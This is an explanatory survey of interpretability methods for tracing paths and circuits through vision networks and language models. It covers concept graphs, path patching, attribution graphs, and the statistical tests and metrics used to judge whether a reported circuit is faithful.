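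To score a link, the program runs the rewritten activations through the layers in between and measures how well the result aligns with the later concept. It divides this alignment score among the earlier concepts using integrated gradients, scaling all the rewritten activations up from zero. It then adds up each concept's share over all positions.

In the eight layers of ResNet-50 for which Kim and colleagues give figures, the rewriting had an error of between 37% and 69% of the length of the original vector, so the graph explains an approximation of the network. Sparse autoencoders had larger errors in six of the eight layers, which is one reason why Kim and colleagues chose clustering. But those six errors were all above 100%, which is worse than replacing the activations with zeros, so the autoencoders may have been trained badly.

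Kim and colleagues tested their links on 100 ImageNet photographs by deleting the earlier concepts one at a time, starting with the highest link score, and measuring how far the later activations moved away from the later concept. Of the attribution methods they compared, integrated gradients gave the steepest fall in alignment. When they added concepts back instead, the alignment at times rose above its normal level before returning to it, because the concepts that opposed the later one came last. The test gives direct evidence about links between layers, but it measures the effect on a later concept, not on the network's prediction.

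In one graph, a small patch of red in an early layer contributed to "bird chest" and then to the class "house finch", even though most of the photograph was grey. In another, ResNet-50 labelled a tiger cat "boxer", a breed of dog. One route led from the lower half of the picture through striped-cat concepts to "tiger cat", and another from the upper half to "boxer". Such a graph gives more detail than a saliency map of the upper half would, but Kim and colleagues judged these cases by inspection rather than by cutting the routes.

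### Granular Concept Circuits: between influence and intervention

*Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) uses single units as the steps, so each step is a specific part of the network. The method starts from the units whose activation on a photograph is in the top 1% for all images. It then sets one of these units to zero, measures how much the activation of each unit in the next layer falls, and divides each fall by the total. Units whose activation rises get a score of zero.

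A link must also pass a test of correlation:

overlap = (images that strongly activate both units) / (images that strongly activate the earlier unit)

The method keeps a link if the fall is unusually large and the overlap is above the average for the later layer. It then repeats the process from the new units until it finds no more links. This produces one circuit for each starting unit. For a photograph of a scoreboard, the method produced 17 circuits, including ones for sky, flags and a clock.

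Kwon and colleagues added the overlap test because zeroing a unit can reveal strong links between units that seem unrelated. But such a link may be a real step in the computation. For example, a wheel detector might respond most to close-ups of bicycles, and a car detector to whole cars. Their top images would then overlap little, even if the network used wheels to detect cars. The test therefore favours links that preserve a concept over links that combine different concepts, and the published examples fit this pattern. One circuit for a peacock goes from blue tones to blue scales to blue patterns.

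Discarding the units that rise would also remove inhibitory links, such as the one through which a1 keeps b2 inactive in the cat scorer. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026), which scores links by activation times gradient, also keeps only positive contributions. Neither method could represent the opposition between left-facing and right-facing dog heads that Olah and colleagues found.

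To test whole circuits, Kwon and colleagues set all the units in them to zero and measured the average class score for 100 ImageNet photographs. They compared this with the score after setting the same number of other units to zero.

| Units set to zero | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | VGG-19 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.17 | 17.46 | 20.94 | 17.34 |
| Units in the circuits | 6.41 | 6.18 | 12.93 | 12.95 |
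| As many units outside the circuits | 16.12 | 14.58 | 19.93 | 15.88 |
| As many random units | 15.66 | 13.80 | 19.03 | 15.01 |

The circuits clearly contain important units. Part of the difference is probably due to activity, because the circuits start from very active units, while a random selection includes many inactive ones. Choosing equally active units outside the circuits would be a fairer control. Kwon and colleagues also conclude that the circuits are complete, because removing outside units did little harm. But they removed only as many units as the circuits contained. To show that nothing important is missing, they would have to remove every unit outside the circuits and check that the circuits still produce the answer.

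Removing links in order of their scores also worsened performance, as expected. An earlier gradient-based method ranked the links slightly better on this test, so zeroing units is not necessarily better than using an influence score.

In the most convincing example, ResNet-50 misclassified one image of a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. Silencing a circuit that responded to soccer balls raised the schipperke score, and so did doubling the activations in a circuit that responded to features of the dog. Both changes were in the direction expected from the meanings given to the circuits, a check that the tricycle and tiger cat examples lack.

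### Cutting the connections themselves

Setting a unit to zero cuts all its outgoing connections at once. Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, cut only the connections that lead to units they have already found to matter. They call this a path intervention. For one class, the procedure is:

1. Cut the connection from one unit in the last hidden layer to the class score.
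2. Run the network on a set of images of the class, and subtract the normal score from the new one. This difference is the treatment effect.
3. Use a t-test to check whether the average effect differs from zero at the 5% level. If the score fell, the unit is critical. If it rose, the unit is harmful to this class.
4. Move back one layer. For each unit there, cut all its connections to the critical units at the same time and repeat the test.

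The cat scorer's response to the complete face shows why cutting connections can work better than removing units. Cutting the connection from b1 to the output lowers y from 1 to 0, so b1 is critical, while cutting the one from b2 changes nothing. The next step cuts only the connection from a1 to b1. The connection from a1 to b2 still keeps b2 shut, so y falls to 0 and a1 is critical as well. Removing a1 entirely would also have cut its connection to b2, leaving y at 1.

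The advantage disappears if the class also includes faces with only whiskers. Then b2 can count as critical too, and the method cuts both of a1's connections at the same time. On the complete face, b1 falls by 1 and b2 rises by 1, so the score does not change. The result for a unit can therefore depend on which images represent the class.

Ahmad and colleagues tested whether they would find the same critical units if they weakened the connections instead of cutting them. In 1,000 runs, they reduced the connections to various strengths, up to about half of normal. At the strengths they report, 98–100% of the selected units appeared in every run. Some of this stability is automatic because the class score is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer. Halving a connection instead of cutting it halves the effect on every image, so the t-test should give the same result.

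Ahmad and colleagues also silenced the critical units in four ImageNet networks, using ten classes. Accuracy on a class dropped sharply before they had silenced 20% of its critical units, and half of the critical units amounted to at most 3.8% of the network. The units are clearly necessary in the intact network, though zeroing them may also do damage through spoofing. They also suggest repairing a network by silencing the units that harm a class. Such a repair needs testing on other classes too, because a unit that lowers the score for "wolf" may stop the network from calling every husky a wolf.

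Even a perfect set of interventions on units would not establish what the units mean. The t-test shows that a connection affects the class score, but not what the filters at either end detect. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their method is for experts and doesn't produce high-level concepts that other people can interpret.

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, instead erase concepts from the network's activations and look for all the smallest sets of concepts that are causally relevant to an outcome. Searching for sets matters when concepts can replace each other, as the ears and whiskers do in the cat scorer.

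### Who supplies the names?

None of these scores produces a name, so a person must either list possible names in advance or assign one after looking at pictures. The method they use determines what happens to a concept that nobody expected.

| Method | Source of the names | If the needed concept is not on a list |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-traced circuits | Researchers who study each filter | They can add a name |
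| ConceptFlow | A fixed list, labelled in advance | Listed concepts take its place |
| Visual Concept Connectome | People who look at groups of image regions | It can appear as a new group if it occupies a region |
| Interlayer Concept Graph | People who look at similar activations and the pixels behind them | It can appear as a new cluster, or get lost in the rewriting |
| Granular Concept Circuits | People who look at each unit's top images | It can appear if single units detect it |
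| Path interventions | Users who inspect the filters' responses | The unit is still found, but has no name |

The problem is most serious for ConceptFlow, because its attention must add up to one. Suppose a filter detects something that is not among the 21 digit concepts and matches all of them equally badly. Each concept then gets 1/21 of the attention, or about 5%, and the method still selects seven of them. The resulting path would not show that the right concept was missing. In the animal network, "quadrupedal" appeared on a path to "seal". Mu and colleagues explain that seals have four limbs and often adopt postures like those of four-legged animals, but "quadrupedal" could also stand in for a concept the list left out.

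People who study filters without a list of concepts can find ones that they would not have thought to include. Olah and colleagues were at first puzzled by filters that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, but concluded that these help to find the edges of objects in front of a blurred background. Naming a filter is still a judgement, and it depends on which pictures people look at. Kim and colleagues describe a sparse autoencoder feature in a vision transformer that was most active on an irrelevant patch of background. When they traced the activation back to the pixels that caused it, they found a heap of spilled pills, and they named the feature "despair".

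Viewers may approve of a name even if it is wrong. In a study by Kwon and colleagues, over 90% of the 33 participants found the connections in the researchers' circuits appropriate, and 70% thought the circuits captured more meaningful and varied concepts than a Visual Concept Connectome. These answers measure how plausible the circuits seem to people. A stricter test would give people the named circuit and ask them to predict how the network would respond to the photograph with a wheel removed or moved above the windows.

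## How does path analysis work in transformers and language models?

In a convolutional network, the weights between two filters are the same for every image. Vision transformers and language models use the transformer architecture, which computes some of its connection weights separately for each input. A path method for transformers therefore has to explain those weights as well as the signals that pass through the connections.

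### The three levels in a transformer

A vision transformer works on patches of an image, and a language model, which predicts how a text continues, works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each patch or token has its own list of numbers, called the residual stream, which is carried through the whole network. Attention heads move information from one position's stream to another's, while blocks of neurons called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process each position separately. Both take input from the stream and add their output to it.

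| Level | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Pixels | Image patches or text tokens |
| Filter | Filters | Neurons, attention heads or sparse-autoencoder features |
| Path | Filters in successive layers | Heads, neurons or features that communicate through the residual stream |

Because components add to the stream instead of replacing it, a signal can skip any of them. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, give the example of a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, whose output is

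f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path: through both layers, through f₁ only, through f₀ only, and through neither. Each additional layer doubles the number of paths. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs, which gives 2²⁴, or about 17 million paths, without counting heads, neurons and positions separately.

### Why the route depends on the input

An attention head computes three lists of numbers from the stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. To decide how much position i receives from position j, it multiplies the query at i by the key at j and turns the results into weights that add up to one:

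weight from j to i = softmax over j of (queryᵢ · keyⱼ)

output at i = Σⱼ (weight from j to i) × valueⱼ

(The usual formula also divides the products by a constant.) Suppose the last token of a sentence can attend to two names, and the products are 3 for the first name and 0 for the second. The weights are then 0.95 and 0.05, so the head passes on almost only the first name. If an earlier layer changes the query so that the products become 0 and 3, the head passes on the second name instead, although neither name's value has changed.

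In a transformer, a signal can affect the output by being carried in a value, or by changing a query or key, which changes how much of the other values gets through. A ReLU gate also controls what gets through, but it is either open or shut. Attention weights vary continuously and depend on two positions at once, so the exact sum over paths for ReLU networks does not cover them.

### Path patching

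Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to find out how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model scored the right name, here "Mary", above the other one in 99.3% of such sentences. To test whether a head sends anything important to a later component, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and save every activation.
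2. Run it on a sentence with the same structure but three unrelated names, so that no name is the right answer, and save the activations again.
3. Run the original sentence once more, but give the later component the head's output from the second sentence. Keep the other heads at their original values, so that the change can't take a detour through them.
4. Let the rest of the network run normally, and measure how much the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John" shrinks.

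In the cat scorer, the original input is the complete face, (1, 1, 1), and the second input is a face with only whiskers, (0, 0, 1), for which a1 is 0.

| Units that receive a1's value from the second input | b1 | b2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b1 only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b2 only | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On the complete face, a1 raises the score by 1 through b1 and lowers it by 1 through b2, so the two effects cancel when both connections are patched.

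In GPT-2 small, Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first patched the direct connections to the output and found three heads that copy a name from earlier in the sentence. They then patched the connections into the queries of those three heads and found four more heads, which influence the answer by reducing the attention paid to "John" rather than by carrying "Mary" to the output themselves. These four receive values from heads that detect that "John" occurs twice. The circuit therefore finds the repeated name, suppresses it and copies the one that remains.

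The whole circuit has 26 heads and produces 87% of the full model's score gap on its own. It includes backup heads that start copying names when the three main heads stop, much as b2 makes up for the loss of a1. Removing all three main heads therefore reduced the gap by only 5%.

The explanation also led to a correct prediction. If the model relies on repetition, a second mention of "Mary" should cause errors. Adding a sentence that repeated "Mary" raised the rate of wrong names from 0.7% to 23.4%, while adding one that repeated "John" gave a rate of 0.4%. Wang, Variengien and colleagues concede that someone could have found such sentences without the circuit.

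*The Same But Different* (2024) points out that path patching on its own only identifies important heads. The descriptions of what the heads do came from looking at where they attend and from separate experiments on what they copy.

### Testing a whole set of paths

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended path patching from one connection to any set of paths. They treat each occurrence of x in the expanded formula as a separate input:

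f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

A researcher lists the paths that supposedly matter. Those paths receive the original text and all others receive a different text. The result is a score:

proportion explained = 1 − (average change in output under the hypothesis) / (average change if no path matters)

Researchers have applied path analysis to a well-known account of how language models repeat earlier text. If "Nathan" has already appeared in a text, a model that reaches another "N" will predict "athan". According to this account, an early head marks each token with the one before it. A later "induction head" then attends to the token marked with "N", which is "athan", and copies it.

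In a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs, the paths in this account explained only 28.2% of the effect of the induction heads on ordinary web text. Adding paths through other first-layer heads raised the figure to 48.6%. The measure is strict, because a hypothesis scores 100% only if it reproduces the model's error on every token. Even so, a circuit can be broadly correct and still omit much of what its heads do.

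### Attribution graphs

Path patching needs a suitable second input, and it usually treats a whole head as one step, although a head may have many unrelated uses. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at the AI company Anthropic that maps the computation behind one output using finer components and no second input.

The replacement model swaps the original model's MLPs for a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network trained to imitate them. The transcoder uses its features to predict MLP outputs from the residual stream, whereas a sparse autoencoder uses its features to reconstruct its own input. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In a test on an 18-layer model, a replacement model with 10 million features predicted the same next token as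 the original model on 50% of prompts, from a set that excluded very predictable ones.

For the prompt under study, the method adds an error term at each layer to correct the transcoder's output, so that the corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original. Because the error terms guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

**Linear attribution.** The method freezes the attention weights, and the constants that rescale the stream, at their values for this prompt. The input to each feature t is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. The contribution of feature s is

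A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of s, and w(s→t) adds up all the direct routes from s to t through the stream and the frozen attention. This is activation times gradient again. In the cat scorer with faint ears, (0.6, 0.6, 1), the links into b2 would be +1 from a2 and −0.4 from a1, which add up to b2's activation of 0.6.

**Pruning.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. To find the important ones, the program ignores the signs of the links and rescales those into each node so that they add up to one. It puts the results in a matrix A and computes

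B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The matrix A² covers all routes with two links, and A³ covers all routes with three. B sums the powers of A, so it gives the total strength of all routes between any two nodes without listing them. The program keeps the nodes and links with the most influence on the output. For one prompt whose answer is an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues report pruning results at four thresholds. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph still accounts for.

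| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

People then name the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group features that play a similar role.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released by Anthropic in October 2024. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might identify the state first, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

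The graph contains both an indirect route and a more direct one from "Dallas" to "Austin". On the indirect route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step route in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named the capital of another state. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model output something other than a capital. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

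The swap is the strongest of these tests because many kinds of damage could stop the model from saying "Austin", but few would make it name the capital of the particular state that the researchers had inserted. The result shows that the model can use the middle step, but not how much the original answer depended on that step rather than on the shortcut.

Some agreements between a graph and an intervention are uninformative. The intervention holds the MLP outputs in a chosen range of layers fixed, apart from the change itself, so some effects on features in that range must agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to effects on the model's answers. The interventions also often pushed features to negative values, which is a stronger change than removing them.

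The same model adds 36 and 59 by two parallel routes, one that estimates the rough size of the answer and another that works out its last digit. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still correct, but the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

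### How often attribution graphs work

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even these examples cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Ameisen and colleagues also compared the graphs with interventions more systematically. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature in the real model. When they disturbed the replacement model and the real one in the same way, the changes one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over further layers, so short links in a graph are more trustworthy than long chains.

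Freezing attention causes some of the worst failures. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". Similarly, when the model picks option B in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer to the letter B without showing how the model identified 1945 as correct. Path patching can test these missing routes because it can change a head's queries and keys.

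Error terms can also hide the explanation. When a request for malware was written with scrambled capitals and spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why the model refused.

A third gap is that a graph of active features leaves out features that were suppressed, even when the suppression helps explain the output. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model gives an answer therefore requires knowing what kept the declining features off. Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

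### Paths in vision transformers

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, look for one influential MLP neuron in every layer. They first scored neurons individually in two networks with almost the same structure but different training. The layers with the most influential neurons in one network had the fewest in the other. They argue that a method should choose a neuron from each layer because information must pass through all of them.

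Their joint attribution score for a set of neurons with activations w₁, w₂, … is

Σₙ wₙ × ∫₀¹ Σₗ ∂F(αw)/∂wₗ dα

where F is the probability of the image's label. The program scales all the chosen neurons up from zero together, as integrated gradients does. It starts in the first layer, picks the neuron with the highest score, and adds one neuron per layer so that the joint score is as high as possible each time.

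Unlike integrated gradients, the formula multiplies the sum of the activations by the sum of the gradients, so each neuron's activation is also multiplied by the other neurons' gradients. Suppose the path already has a neuron with activation 1 and a constant gradient of 2, and there are two candidates for the next layer.

| Candidate | Activation | Gradient | Joint attribution score | Actual joint contribution |
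|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | (1 + 3) × (2 + 0) = 8 | 1×2 + 3×0 = 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | (1 + 1) × (2 + 1) = 6 | 1×2 + 1×1 = 3 |

The search would choose A, which has no effect on the output. The definition also sets every chosen neuron to a given value, so a signal from one chosen neuron to the next doesn't count towards the score. The search therefore finds a set of neurons with high joint scores, but doesn't show that they pass signals to one another.

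Researchers have to use ablation to test whether the chosen neurons matter. Wang, Liu and colleagues report that the paths they found affected predictions more than those found by existing methods. They also found that images of the same class tend to share a path, and that classes with similar meanings have similar paths.

*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* applies Anthropic's link formula to images, using transcoders with 49,152 features per layer. It examines how a network recognises abstract concepts that photographs cannot show directly. One icon for "angry", for example, combines fire with an upset face. The study collected 269,610 icons for 1,355 concepts and traced circuits in CLIP and DINOv2.

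In CLIP, colours and simple shapes dominated the circuits, and objects and abstract concepts became more prominent in later layers. When an icon consisted of the written word, many paths instead went from simple visual features to text features. This pattern was much weaker in DINOv2, which learned from images without captions. The same concept can therefore reach the output through different paths, depending on the image.

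To test the circuits, the study added random noise to the features on the strongest paths. At the highest noise level, the probability of the correct concept fell by a factor of about 4 when the noise covered the top 10% of the circuit's flow, and by a factor of about 30 when it covered 90%. Adding the same noise to an equal number of features outside the circuit changed the probability by less than 1%. As with the Granular Concept Circuits, the control matched the number of features but not how active they were.

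In the opposite test, which left only the circuit's features in place, CLIP's score for the concept was about as low as with a random circuit. Restoring the most active 3% of outside features brought back half of the score, and restoring 4% brought back 98%. With a random circuit in place of the real one, restoring 4% brought back less than a quarter. The circuit is therefore necessary but far from sufficient. If the percentages refer to all outside features, 4% is a substantial addition, because only about 2% of a layer's features are active at any one patch.

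The feature names in these circuits may also be misleading. A language model listed what was visible in each icon, and the method named each feature using only the list for its icon. The name therefore fits the icon even if the feature responds to something else. Human annotators found a specific relation between the named feature and the abstract concept in 74.6% of the links they could classify, compared with 22.9% when the concepts were mismatched.

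### Assigning an effect to one of several routes

A neuron can affect the output through several attention heads, so knowing that it matters does not show which head carried its signal. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) separate these routes in small language models that have to continue "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are".

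They measure a neuron's effect by giving it the activation it had on the other sentence and seeing how far the model's preference moves towards the other verb. They then repeat the swap while holding what one head carries from the neuron's position at its original value:

effect through the head = effect of the swap − effect of the swap with that head blocked

In the cat scorer, replacing a1 with its value on the whiskers-only face has a total effect of 0. With the connection to b1 blocked, the effect is +1, so the effect through b1 is 0 − 1 = −1, which matches the path patching result.

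Blocking one head at a time would miss heads that can replace each other, so Yao and colleagues also block both candidate heads together. They assign a neuron to neither head only if it keeps more than 95% of its effect when both are blocked.

The study followed pythia-1b, a model with about a billion weights, through its training. The table shows how important three attention heads were at three points in training. Each score is the lower of two percentages: how much of the preference for the right verb disappears when the head's output is replaced by its average, and how far the preference moves when the output is swapped between the two sentences.

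| Head | Step 5,000 | Step 18,000 | Step 143,000 (end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, head 7 | 51.2% | 24.5% | 3.9% |
| Layer 15, head 2 | 24.2% | 15.1% | 14.2% |
| Layer 13, head 7 | 11.5% | 41.1% | 67.1% |

The model had learned the task by step 2,000, with 99.0% accuracy, and ended at 94.8%. The main route moved from one attention head to another while the model's behaviour barely changed, so testing only its answers would have missed the move. Many of the same neurons stayed important but began to send their signal through the new head.

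Yao and colleagues reduced the circuit in the finished model to 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject detect plurals, the head carries this information to the end of the phrase, and eight neurons there adjust the scores of the verbs. Replacing the circuit's activations with averages removed 78% of the preference for the right verb. Doing the same to every neuron in the layers along this route, about 6,000 times as many neurons, removed 83%.

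The circuit worked almost as well on sentences from Wikipedia (73%), but failed when an adverb such as "often" came just before the verb. Yao and colleagues chose some of the neurons by hand and left out a weaker route through another head.

A circuit of ordinary neurons needs no replacement model and has no error terms. Arora and colleagues (2026) found that such circuits can be as sparse as circuits of sparse-autoencoder features. If this holds for larger models, researchers could avoid one source of error in attribution graphs. They would still need to map each trained model separately. In ten training runs of a smaller Pythia model with different random seeds, the leading attention head was rarely the same, and in six of the runs it changed after the model had learned the task.

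## When can a reported path be trusted?

In the cat scorer, removing a1 or a2 alone leaves the score y for the complete face at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Someone who tested one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the score needs at least one of them.

### What a pathway should pass

Most studies judge a pathway by some version of four tests:

- Sufficiency: if everything outside the pathway is replaced, the behaviour survives.
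- Necessity: if the pathway is replaced and the rest left alone, the behaviour disappears.
- Minimality: the pathway has no superfluous parts.
- Comparison with chance: random pathways of the same size preserve the behaviour less well, and removing them does less damage.

For the complete face, the pair a1 and b1 is sufficient. It is also minimal, because y falls to 0 if only one of the two units is kept. The only other pair that does as well is a2 and b2. But a1 and b1 are not necessary, because the whiskers still activate y when both units are set to zero.

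Wang, Variengien and colleagues added a harder test, completeness, when they studied how GPT-2 small fills in a name. For every subset K of the circuit C, they compare the circuit without K to the full model M without K:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

F is the average gap between the scores of the right and wrong names. For the cat scorer, we use y as F. Removing a1 from the pathway of a1 and b1 gives 0, but removing it from the full scorer gives 1, so the pathway is incomplete.

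Their circuit of 26 attention heads has about 67 million subsets, so they tested a sample. Random subsets and whole groups of similar heads gave small differences. A search that added heads to K one by one to make the difference as large as possible reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal gap of 3.56. They also tried a smaller circuit without the backup heads, which came within 0.1 of the full model's gap, while the 26-head circuit was off by 0.46. Testing only for sufficiency would therefore have favoured the smaller circuit, even though it was the worse explanation because it was easier to prove incomplete.

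### How the replacement value changes the verdict

All these tests require a replacement value for the removed units. Suppose half the photographs in a collection show complete faces and half show only whiskers. The table gives y for the complete face when the units outside the pathway take three replacement values.

| Pathway kept | Zero | Average over the collection | Value on the whiskers-only face |
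|---|---|---|---|
| a1 and b1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| a2 and b2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two pathways tie at 100% of the normal score with zeros, but with averages one gets 150% and the other 50%. In the last two columns, even an empty pathway gets the full score because the collection contains only cats, so a useful comparison input must have a different correct answer.

Test results for real circuits are just as sensitive to how the test is done. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices in such a test, including the replacement value, whether to replace whole components or single connections, and whether to replace them at every word. Seven earlier studies each combined these choices differently.

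The name-completion circuit originally kept 87% of the model's score gap, but a retest showed that this figure depends on how it is measured. Replacing connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. Replacing activations with those from another sentence gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, and replacing activations at every word also lowered the scores. Some combinations of these choices put the circuit above 100% and others below 0%. The score also depended on whether the gaps were averaged before or after being converted to percentages. It varied widely between sentences, so a good average can hide many sentences on which the circuit behaves differently from the model.

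To test whether the choice of replacement value affects which circuit is correct, Miller and colleagues used a tiny transformer whose weights came from a written program instead of training. It calculates the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection carries each character's position to a later component, and these positions are the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero destroys that information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit under that test, but it doesn't count when it is replaced with its value on another input, because nothing changes. Three automatic search methods had looked imperfect because they used values from other inputs, while the reference circuit assumed zeros. When the reference circuit matched the method of replacement, all three found it perfectly.

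Miller and colleagues conclude that the replacement value partly defines the task. Replacing with zeros tests how the model does everything the task needs, including recognising that a name should come next, while replacing with averages over similar sentences tests only how it chooses the name. Both are reasonable things to study, but researchers have to say which one they are testing.

A comparison with random neurons can show that a model depends on the selected neurons, but not that they carry information about a particular input. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used multiple-choice questions about capital cities to select 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Setting them to zero reduced the gap between the right and wrong answers by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons had a similar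 effect on new questions. But replacing their activations with those from other questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly constant. There was therefore no evidence that these neurons carried information about any particular capital.

### How published circuits perform

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned the criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six known circuits. To test equivalence, they check whether the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a given example. To test independence, they remove the circuit and check whether the performance of what remains is still related to the full model's. To test minimality, they add a random path to the circuit and check whether each original connection matters more than the added ones.

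| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two programs compiled into transformers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repeating earlier text | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing the documentation of a Python function | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Completing a name | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a year later than a given one | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test is very strict because it counts how often the circuit or the model does better and ignores the size of the difference, so a circuit that is always slightly worse fails. Passing the independence test is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the test misses a real relationship.

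The four circuits from trained models did much better when compared with random circuits. The circuits for names and years were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. Removing any of the four did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the network. The four circuits still contained unnecessary parts. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections from the year circuit, and about a fifth from the name circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

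When Shi and colleagues used activations from altered inputs, replacing the entire model oddly did less damage on the name and year tasks than replacing only the circuit. They suspect artefacts in the test data, but suppression can produce the same pattern. In the cat scorer, removing b1 takes y to 0 for the complete face, but removing a1 as well brings y back to 1.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a benchmark that compares methods of finding circuits. It scores a circuit C against the full network N:

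f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the gap between the scores of the right answer and the altered input's answer, and ∅ is the network with every component replaced. Subtracting m(∅) gives an empty circuit a score of 0. The benchmark computes f for circuits that keep between 0.1% and 100% of the connections, plots f against circuit size, and measures the area between this curve and 1. A smaller area is better, and values of f above 1 count against a method as much as values below 1.

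The table shows this distance for the name task on GPT-2 small. The last column measures how well each method ranks the true connections above the others in a different model, which was trained to contain a known circuit. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| How the method ranks connections | Distance from full model | Recovery of known circuit |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.75 | 0.44 |
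| Replacing each connection in turn | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Gradient estimate, values from altered inputs | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Gradient estimate, average values | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients on activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |

Replacing each connection in turn gave the most faithful circuits on GPT-2 but ranked the known connections worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues note that they ran this slow method on fewer examples, and that testing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing several. The gradient estimate with average values had the opposite pattern, partly because the faithfulness test uses values from altered inputs. The two columns describe different models, so they don't prove that faithfulness and correctness conflict, but they do show that a method's success on one is poor evidence of its success on the other.

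### When other units take over

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found behaviour similar to that of GPT-2 small's backup heads in a language model with 7 billion weights. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time while the model completed 1,209 factual statements. A later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and MLPs that normally lower the score of the top answer lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score. The model behaved this way even though it was trained without dropout, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues had suggested as the cause of backup behaviour.

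In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured how much the rest of a network compensates on ordinary text when a single attention head is removed. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the right word, but removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. They found such compensation in several families of models, mainly in later layers. The amount varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded the head's own contribution.

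Some of this compensation is a side effect of the intervention. Removing a head usually shrinks the numbers in the residual stream, and the model's final normalisation step then scales up the remaining evidence. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling alone makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution, though they caution that the figure is imprecise.

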